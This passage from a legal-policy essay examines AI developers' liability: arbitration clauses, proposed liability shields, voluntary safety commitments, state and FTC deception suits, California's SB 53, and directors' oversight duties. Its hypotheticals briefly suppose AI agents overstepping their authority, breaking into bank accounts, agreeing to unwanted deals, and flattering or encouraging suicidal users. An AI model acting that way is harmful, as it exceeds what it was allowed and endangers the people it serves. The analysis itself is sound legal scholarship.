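Congress has not yet been willing to go that far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. This September, Senate negotiators were working on another bill that would override state AI laws, but they had published no text (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

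### Terms of service

Developers' terms can limit liability to very small amounts. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have capped its liability at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Suppose a customer who pays $20 a month loses $31,000 because an agent agrees to a sponsorship he didn't want. If a court enforced that cap, he could recover at most $240.

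AI developers' terms of service usually send disputes to arbitration. A private arbitrator decides the case without a jury and generally without a public ruling, so the decision doesn't help the next plaintiff. The Federal Arbitration Act makes most of these clauses enforceable, including those that stop customers from suing as a group. Arbitration may be quicker and cheaper than court for a billing dispute, which is the main argument for it, but in a case about a death it would also keep the evidence out of public view.

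Courts are less willing to enforce a waiver when someone has been hurt. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to let a hospital make patients give up negligence claims as a condition of treatment, because patients needed the service and couldn't bargain over the terms. The court later held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that even a recreational programme can't use a waiver to avoid liability for gross negligence. Marketing a chatbot for health advice would give courts a reason to compare it to a hospital, although it isn't one.

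People can usually cancel contracts they made as minors. In *Coughenour v. Del Taco* (2020), a California appeal court held that a restaurant worker who had signed an arbitration agreement at 16 cancelled it by filing a lawsuit after she turned 18. But in *E.K.D. v. Facebook* (2012), a federal court in Illinois held that minors who kept using Facebook couldn't reject its clause on where to sue. A mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character Technologies had tried to force her into arbitration and limit its liability to $100 because her son had accepted its terms at 15. The company denied claiming that its liability to her was limited to that amount.

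When a user dies, state law also affects whether an arbitration clause the user accepted binds the family. California generally treats a wrongful death claim as belonging to the family, so the clause usually doesn't bind them. In *Laizure v. Avante at Leesburg* (2013), however, Florida's Supreme Court held that a nursing home resident's arbitration agreement did bind his heirs.

People who never opened an account with a developer haven't agreed to its terms. They include Suzanne Adams, the victims in Tumbler Ridge and the bank customers in the hacking hypothetical. A developer's business partners may also be unable to use its terms. In an antitrust suit by ChatGPT users, Microsoft failed to force their claims into arbitration, though it did get the antitrust claim dismissed (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

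### The RISE Act

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced one for AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act would make a developer immune from civil suits over its model's errors if it published the model's specifications and known limitations and kept them up to date. The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness, deliberate misconduct or harm to consumers who use a model directly, so it wouldn't protect OpenAI in *Raine*.

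The best argument for the RISE Act is that it would give developers a reason to look for faults and disclose them. Suppose a model that reads X-rays often misses small tumours in one type of scan. Under present law, a developer that documents this creates evidence against itself. If the Act passed, the developer would gain protection by publishing the problem, and the radiologist could check those scans more carefully.

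The disadvantage is that the radiologist or the patient would bear the cost of an error that the developer might have fixed cheaply. A doctor can read that a model misses some tumours but can't retrain it. A better version would withhold immunity when the developer knew of a fault and could reasonably have corrected it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first.

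### The Illinois bill

Senate Bill 3444, introduced in Illinois in 2026, would protect developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI reportedly supported the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available, and Anthropic reportedly lobbied against it. The bill doesn't appear to have passed.

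Oddly, under the bill, a developer could owe damages for carelessly injuring 20 people but nothing for carelessly injuring 200. Supporters could reply that the threat of damages adds little because no company can pay for a true catastrophe. But the largest developers could easily pay $1 billion, and even a company that can't pay every victim can pay some of them.

Developers would also have to do little in return for immunity. California and New York have already passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety information, so some companies could qualify in Illinois mainly by posting documents they had to write anyway. A company would lose the protection only for intentional or reckless conduct, so it could publish a mediocre safety plan, follow it carelessly and remain immune.

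### Whether shields are worth having

The general argument for liability shields is that juries are unpredictable and see only the person who was hurt. A start-up can't easily insure against a risk nobody can price, and it may abandon a useful medical tool that a larger rival could afford to defend in court. With a clear rule, the company knows in advance what it has to do.

That argument supports protecting a company that has met a demanding standard, but not one that has merely published something. It also doesn't settle who should pay the victims. Congress dealt with that problem in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which limited suits against vaccine makers and set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines. Neither the RISE Act nor the Illinois bill includes such a fund, so victims would lose a claim without getting anything in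 return.

Liability shields are also hard to remove. Congress passed Section 230 when the commercial internet was small, and it still protects some of the world's largest companies 30 years later. If legislators want to shield AI developers during an uncertain period, they should give the protection an expiry date and make companies argue for its renewal.

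## How voluntary safety promises become enforceable

Some developers want legislatures to limit their liability, but most of the leading ones have also publicly promised to test their models and control the risks. These promises are rarely contracts, because the public gave nothing in return, so someone who is hurt by a model can't sue just because the developer broke its word. She needs a legal rule that attaches consequences to the promise, and several of these rules allow only a government to bring a case.

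### What developers have promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They agreed to red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack them to find flaws. They also agreed to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models can and can't do. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, research social risks, and work on problems such as cancer.

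At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the best-known examples. Each describes how the company tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and which safeguards it will add if a model has those abilities. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

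*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Companies should monitor their models and stop them from entering other people's systems. An internal team, and then an outside auditor, should check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved. The accord originally had no deadlines. According to Stan, the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors now also applies to forming the internal team and announcing a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

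President Trump called the accord morally binding. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies decide the scope of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable. He sees a path towards self-regulation but thinks the accord leaves questions open. Wheeler's objection also matters for enforcement, because a company that chooses what its auditor examines can keep its promise without changing much.

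At least nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text, in which developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to have a way of shutting down any model within their control, including during training and internal use. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power. The shutdown promise is still the easiest to enforce, because a company either has such a mechanism or doesn't. It would be much harder to prove that a company had refused an evaluation that was "appropriate".

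### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

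The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero. The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower one fits the individual scores it reports.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, writes in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that companies have followed only half of the 2023 commitments. The study behind this claim doesn't show that, because a company scored zero if the researchers found no public evidence, even if it had done the work privately. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Other scores are probably too high, since most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound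 and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

The study is better evidence that the commitments were flawed. Nobody had arranged to check whether the companies kept them, and some were too vague to check. For example, companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what that involved. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them. A court would need this too, because it can't decide whether a company broke a promise without knowing what the company promised to do.

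### Taking on a task and doing it carelessly

Someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse failed. The US Supreme Court said that the Coast Guard didn't have to provide a lighthouse. Once it did, and sailors came to rely on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

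The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts sets out the general rule. Section 323 covers someone who undertakes to provide a service that he should recognise as necessary for another person's safety. He is liable for physical harm caused by performing it carelessly if his carelessness increased the risk or the other person relied on him. Section 324A extends the rule to third parties, who can recover damages if the carelessness increased the risk, if the defendant had taken over a duty that someone else owed them, or if they or the recipient of the service relied on the defendant.

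Suppose a developer tells parents that it will alert them if their child discusses suicide with its chatbot. A mother stops checking her son's phone because she trusts the alerts. Because the developer set up the system carelessly, no alert arrives, and the boy harms himself. The family has a good claim because the developer took on a specific protective task and the mother relied on it when she stopped checking the phone.

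General commitments are much weaker grounds for a claim. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women who said silicone breast implants had injured them sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the toxicity of silicone for the implants' maker. California's Supreme Court held that Dow Chemical had not undertaken to make the implants safe just by doing that research. A developer that signed a commitment to "advance AI safety research" could similarly argue that it had not undertaken to make its products safe.

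Many claims also fail because the defendant's carelessness didn't increase the risk of harm. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), property developers had agreed to install traffic lights at a dangerous junction but had not finished when a man was hurt there. The California Supreme Court held that they weren't liable, because the delay left the junction as dangerous as it had been before. The families in Tumbler Ridge would face this problem if they argued that OpenAI had undertaken to review violent conversations. A careless review may have missed a chance to reduce the danger, but it probably didn't increase it, and nobody in the town knew of the review or relied on it.

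The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord could also be sued. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court held an insurer liable to workers hurt when a construction hoist fell, because the insurer had carelessly inspected the site for safety. An auditor that carelessly approves a developer's controls might owe a similar duty to people the model injures, depending on what the auditor agreed to examine.

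Both sections cover only physical harm, so they wouldn't help the account holders whose money an AI agent took. Courts also disagree about whether a promise alone is enough or whether the defendant must have begun the work.

### Deceiving consumers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and was material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was injured.

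The FTC has used section 5 of the FTC Act for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had shared information it had told users they could keep private. The settlement led to a binding order, and Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 over charges that it had violated the order. A weakness of section 5 is that the FTC generally can't obtain a civil penalty for a first deceptive act, however serious. Consumers also can't sue under the section.

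Every state has its own consumer protection law. These laws often allow larger penalties or private lawsuits, but they also have gaps. Florida's, for example, doesn't apply to claims for personal injury or death, so a family couldn't use it to seek damages for a relative's death.

Many safety statements are too vague to count as deceptive. Courts call claims like "we take safety seriously" puffery, because no reasonable customer would treat them as facts she could check. "We test every model for self-harm risks before release" can be deceptive, because it is false if the company skipped the tests for one model. Promises about the future are harder to judge. A company that sincerely promised in 2023 to spend more on safety did not lie just because it changed its mind in 2024. But if it kept advertising the promise after abandoning it, the advertisement was misleading.

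A developer may argue that its statements about AI safety are part of a public debate and so have full First Amendment protection. Nike made the same argument after an activist accused it of lying about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike had made factual claims about its own business to people who might buy its shoes. By that reasoning, a developer can argue freely that regulation is unnecessary but can be liable for misdescribing its own tests.

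A company's promise can also support a claim that Section 230 would otherwise block. The anonymous messaging app YOLO had told users that it would identify and ban people who bullied others. After a teenager who had received abusive messages died by suicide, his family alleged that YOLO had ignored requests to do so. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected the product liability claims but let the misrepresentation claims proceed, because those depended on YOLO's own promise rather than on a general duty to police messages.

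### The state suits against OpenAI

Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot when it sued Character Technologies in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, accusing them of helping mass shooters, encouraging suicide and getting children hooked on an unsafe product, according to The Week's *Florida sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT harms kids*.

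Florida says that OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act by presenting ChatGPT as safe, and that it created a public nuisance. The state wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data on children under 13 without a parent's consent. According to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, the state also seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the maximum would be $1 billion.

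On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts, using the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, and falsely called ChatGPT trustworthy and reliable. The states say ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice. They rely mainly on consumer protection law. Some add privacy claims over children's data, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of AI agents.

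The states also allege that OpenAI looked safer than it was because of, among other things, its non-profit origins, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that it claimed for its app. The age ratings are probably the states' best evidence, because parents use such ratings to decide what their children may download. The computing pledge is specific enough to check, but few people choose a chatbot based on its maker's research budget, and the states would have to show that the pledge mattered to consumers.

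OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many rival products lack, and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It cited its parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens. These improvements don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI's earlier statements were false. The states may also have new statements to test, since Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the non-profit Common Sense Media rated the teen version an "unacceptable risk" in October.

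The nine suits against OpenAI are at an early stage, and no court has found that it deceived anyone. A larger group of states has been investigating the company since June. OpenAI said it would engage constructively with them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

The FTC is also investigating. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models. A subpoena shows only that the agency wants information, and the FTC has not publicly accused either company of deception.

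### Misleading investors

A false safety claim can also mislead people who buy a company's shares. Investors who sue under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, that they relied on the statement when they bought or sold shares, and that they lost money because of it. The rule covers shares in private companies as well as publicly traded ones.

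After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was safe. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the company already knew one of the plane's flight control systems posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the case without admitting or denying the charges. An AI developer would take a similar risk if it told investors that a model had passed its safety tests when staff had reported that the model had failed.

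General statements of principle carry less legal risk for a company. Investors sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive, who had promoted the company's code of ethics, resigned for violating it. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit held that the code described what the company hoped for and didn't promise that everyone would comply.

Securities law compensates investors for their losses, but not the people a product injured. A developer could therefore pay its shareholders over a false safety claim while people harmed by the same model received nothing.

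### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York have made the previously voluntary safety framework compulsory. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to follow it closely.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations | Largely the same companies |
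| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it uses outside evaluators. If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

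Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two outside teams will test every new model for hacking skills, but then releases a model that only one team has tested. California's attorney general could sue the developer for not following its framework, without showing that the model hurt anyone or that any customer had read the document. If the developer also announced that both teams had finished, that announcement would be a second violation.

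The first public dispute under the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if such a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the text was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules can leave itself this kind of defence, though a court wouldn't have to accept the company's reading.

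SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. A developer's framework can comply without mentioning flattery or suicidal users, so the law does little for the families in the ChatGPT cases, who also can't sue under it. Employees, however, can sue if a developer punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger.

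The penalties are also small for these companies. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest developer subject to the main duties, and 0.005 per cent for one that takes in $20 billion. The laws probably rely more on embarrassment and on the evidence that a violation gives other plaintiffs.

### Whether companies will promise less

If a company can be sued for breaking a promise but not for staying silent, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. The public would then lose commitments that companies might have kept voluntarily. Courts already accept a version of this argument when they decline to treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard of care.

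There is some evidence that developers respond this way. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further. This is a sensible way to comply, but it leaves the more ambitious promises in the document that is harder to enforce.

Companies also weaken promises that nobody enforces. In April 2025, before SB 53 became law, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without similar ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, citing competition. SB 53 had taken effect less than two months earlier, so legal caution might have contributed, but competition is enough to explain both changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that companies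 can quietly abandon voluntary commitments that no longer suit their business.

Silence is also less attractive than the objection assumes. Business customers want to know how a developer tests its models, and parents want to know whether a chatbot is suitable for their children. A developer that says nothing still owes reasonable care, and it can't show a jury that it followed a good published policy. Privacy law offers a partial precedent. After the FTC began suing companies over broken privacy promises, a website could reduce its risk by making no promises. California removed that option in 2004 by requiring commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it, but many of the resulting policies were long and vague.

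SB 53 has the same weakness. A developer that promises ten tests and runs nine has broken the law, while one that promises three and runs three has obeyed it, despite doing a third as much testing. The exception for reasonable, good-faith statements doesn't help the first developer, because it covers statements about a company's framework, not failures to follow it. Attorneys general could reduce the problem by suing over concealment and leaving minor, openly admitted lapses alone. To eliminate the problem, a legislature or regulator would have to set a minimum number of tests for both developers, whatever they promised.

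## What company directors owe, and to whom

A developer's board of directors can order more safety tests than the law requires. Directors owe a duty of care in managing the business, but they owe it to the company and its shareholders, not to people the company might injure. If a board approves a hasty release and the model empties a stranger's bank account, the stranger can sue the company for negligence but generally can't sue the directors for managing it badly. Only the company, or shareholders acting for it, can do that.

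Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, the legal home of OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large American companies.

### Protection for bad decisions

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut that presumption, the court won't consider whether the directors' decision was wise. Courts defer to directors because companies have to take risks, and a judge who sees a decision only after it has gone wrong may wrongly think the outcome was predictable.

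The business judgment rule doesn't protect directors who decide without informing themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without having read the agreement. The ruling alarmed boards, and in 1986 the state's legislature let companies adopt clauses that excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. These clauses, now common, don't cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law, so shareholders who sue over a safety failure usually have to prove one of those.

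The business judgment rule protects cautious directors too. A shareholder who sued over OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra would almost certainly lose, because a board can reasonably believe that a bad release would cost more than a delay. The law therefore usually allows directors to pay for a safeguard, and those who say their duty to shareholders prevents it are usually wrong, even if they share Friedman's view that managers work for the owners.

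### The duty to oversee the company

Directors can also harm a company by neglecting it. In *Caremark* (1996), a healthcare company had paid about $250 million over allegations that it illegally rewarded doctors for referring patients. Its shareholders complained that the directors should have noticed. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about possible lawbreaking reaches them.

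The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Chancellor William Allen's *Caremark* standard for directors' oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. The court classed a breach of the oversight duty as disloyalty, so charter clauses that excuse directors' carelessness don't apply. The shareholders still lost, because the bank had a reasonable reporting system.

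According to Directors & Boards' *Board Responsibility for AI Risk Oversight*, directors can breach this duty by utterly failing to set up a reasonable system for getting information, or by having a system and consciously failing to monitor it. Either way, the shareholder must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job (*Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019)).

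Shareholders who sued directors for failures of oversight rarely got past a motion to dismiss until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell made only ice cream, and in 2015 three people died after a listeria outbreak in its factories. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and its minutes recorded no discussion of those reports. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that this didn't show the board itself had a system for monitoring safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the central holding, that a court may infer bad faith if a board makes no effort to inform itself about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation".

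Two years later the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, applied *Marchand* to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), they alleged that the board had no way of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first and the second. The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, and the case then settled for $237.5 million (JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*). Because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, the directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, and the victims' families had to bring their own claims.

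### When a board ignores safety warnings

Suppose a developer's researchers report that its new AI agent breaks into bank accounts during tests, and the company releases it anyway. The directors' liability would depend on what reports they had arranged to receive and how they responded to them.

If a manager filed the report away and the board had no committee or regular briefing on safety, the case would resemble Blue Bell's. If the directors received the report and moved on to discussing the launch date, the case would be more like Boeing's after the first crash. But if the directors questioned the researchers, ordered another safeguard and then approved the release, they would probably not be liable even if the safeguard failed.

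A warning inside the company doesn't prove that the board knew about it. Even if OpenAI's global affairs team overruled two employees before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, as the plaintiffs allege, a shareholder would still need evidence about the directors. Senior managers may be easier to hold liable, because the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers have an oversight duty within their own areas of responsibility (The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026)). By that reasoning, a head of safety who knowingly suppressed the researchers' report could be liable to the company.

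Shareholders can ask to inspect board minutes before they sue, and minutes that never mentioned safety helped the plaintiff in *Marchand*. Directors therefore have a reason to discuss safety and record that they did.

The board committees that six developers promised under the White House accord will make it harder to prove that directors made no attempt at oversight, since a committee that meets is at least an attempt. They may also make it easier to prove that directors ignored warnings, because auditors will send the committees findings that directors can't later claim never to have seen. Directors can rely on experts, but Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Delaware law doesn't protect blind reliance. He is writing about companies that use AI, but the same applies to a developer's board that hires an auditor and never reads the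 results.

### Why the missing statute matters more here

A developer cannot defeat a negligence claim by arguing that it owed nothing because no statute forbade the release. That argument is much more effective against a claim that the company's directors failed in their oversight.

Hackers used software made by SolarWinds to break into its customers' systems, and shareholders sued the directors for neglecting cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. According to NACD's *Artificial Intelligence*, the court treated cybersecurity as a business risk and held that failing to oversee such a risk supports a claim only if the failure violates positive law, which in practice means statutes and regulations. Food and aviation regulators had written detailed safety rules that applied to Blue Bell and Boeing, but an AI developer's board that ignored warnings about a flattering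 chatbot could argue that no comparable rule existed.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a company that skips a test promised in its framework breaks the law. If the directors know this and let it continue, shareholders could accuse them of knowingly breaking the law, which the law professor Robert Rhee, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists as a separate form of bad faith. Delaware law doesn't let directors break the law for profit, even if the test would cost more than the fine.

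A broken promise can have the same effect once a regulator has acted on it. Meta's shareholders sought $8 billion from its directors and officers, alleging in part that they had let the company violate the federal order that followed Facebook's broken privacy promises. The trial began on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled the next day. Yehonatan Shiman, also on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, thinks this was perhaps the first time an oversight claim against a public company's director had reached trial in Delaware.

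### Whether to extend the duty to AI safety

Some scholars want the oversight duty to cover serious AI risks even when no binding law covers them. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* would extend the duty to a risk that is widespread and affects something the company relies on heavily, if voluntary standards indicate that the company should act. It cites the SolarWinds case, which is weak support because the shareholders lost.

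*Marchand* supports this argument better. Blue Bell's board needed to hear about listeria because contaminated ice cream could kill customers and ruin a company that sold nothing else. Both reasons would have held without food regulations, and both apply to a company that sells only AI models. Matera's account also addresses the worry that judges don't understand AI, because a court in an oversight case examines whether directors made a sustained effort to understand and review a risk and doesn't have to evaluate the model.

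Stephen Bainbridge, a corporate law scholar, argued after the 2008 financial crisis that courts should be wary of applying *Caremark* to risk management, because deciding which risks to control is hard to separate from deciding which to take. Directors may never break the law for profit, but shareholders expect them to take commercial risks. If judges could review those choices whenever something went badly wrong, little would remain of the business judgment rule. The title of Shiman's article, *How Caremark Has Become Oversized*, suggests a similar concern. Directors would also have trouble knowing what the law required. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* notes that AI regulation is fragmented, while in other areas company and securities law give boards a baseline, such as rules for audit committees.

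These objections are stronger against courts reviewing how a board responded to a warning than against courts requiring the board to have some way of receiving warnings. A court could hold that a developer's directors must get regular reports on dangers to life, without deciding which models they may release. This requirement would cost companies little. But any damages would still go to the company, so even a broad oversight duty would help victims only by preventing some injuries.

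### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before selling shares to the public. The document states that the company's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

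In July 2026 the Court of Chancery ruled in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* on a financing deal approved by the board of MPower, a student lender and public benefit corporation that was short of cash. According to Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, the court held that directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while those of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests with other people's. MPower's directors therefore didn't have to get the highest price when control of the company changed hands.

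The court dismissed all the claims under a safe harbour in the Delaware statute (Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*). The safe harbour protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and didn't decide something that no person of sound judgment would approve. A board can use this protection to delay a profitable model for safety or to release a risky one because the company needs the money.

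The people whose interests the directors must weigh can't sue if the directors weigh them badly. Only shareholders can, and they need to hold 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less (SoftwareSeni's *Can AI Governance Survive the Public Markets*). A pension fund with a large enough stake could therefore sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the public, while a member of the public injured by Claude could not. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the corporate form doesn't make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". British law has a similar weakness, because the Companies Act 2006 requires directors of every company to have regard to the company's effect on the community, but they owe that duty to the company.

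Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the board. Shareholders have much less influence. The seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters through a single special share (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). This structure may protect safety-minded directors from investors who want faster growth. But it depends on the trustees' judgment, and the public does not elect them. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the company went public, that a supermajority of the company's investors could terminate the arrangement.

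### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later set up a business under the charity's control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) reports that Microsoft invested $10 billion within months of ChatGPT's release. In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days of his dismissal. The board clearly had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't use that power without risking the collapse of the business.

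When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because they supervise charities. OpenAI agreed to several conditions in return.

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' profits against it.
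- The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the model is within the risk limits that OpenAI has set for itself.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to these arrangements.

The second condition goes well beyond an ordinary public benefit corporation's duty to balance competing interests. Under the third, the committee can't treat a model as acceptable merely because no rule prohibits it. The same principle applies in negligence law.

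Oversight is the weak point, because the OpenAI Foundation and the company had almost the same directors when the conditions took effect, and the agreement required only two Foundation directors to be independent of the company's board within a year. Enforcement falls to two elected attorneys general, who have many other responsibilities. The conditions may also change, and a critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them so it could go public at a good price.

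### What Anthropic had to tell investors

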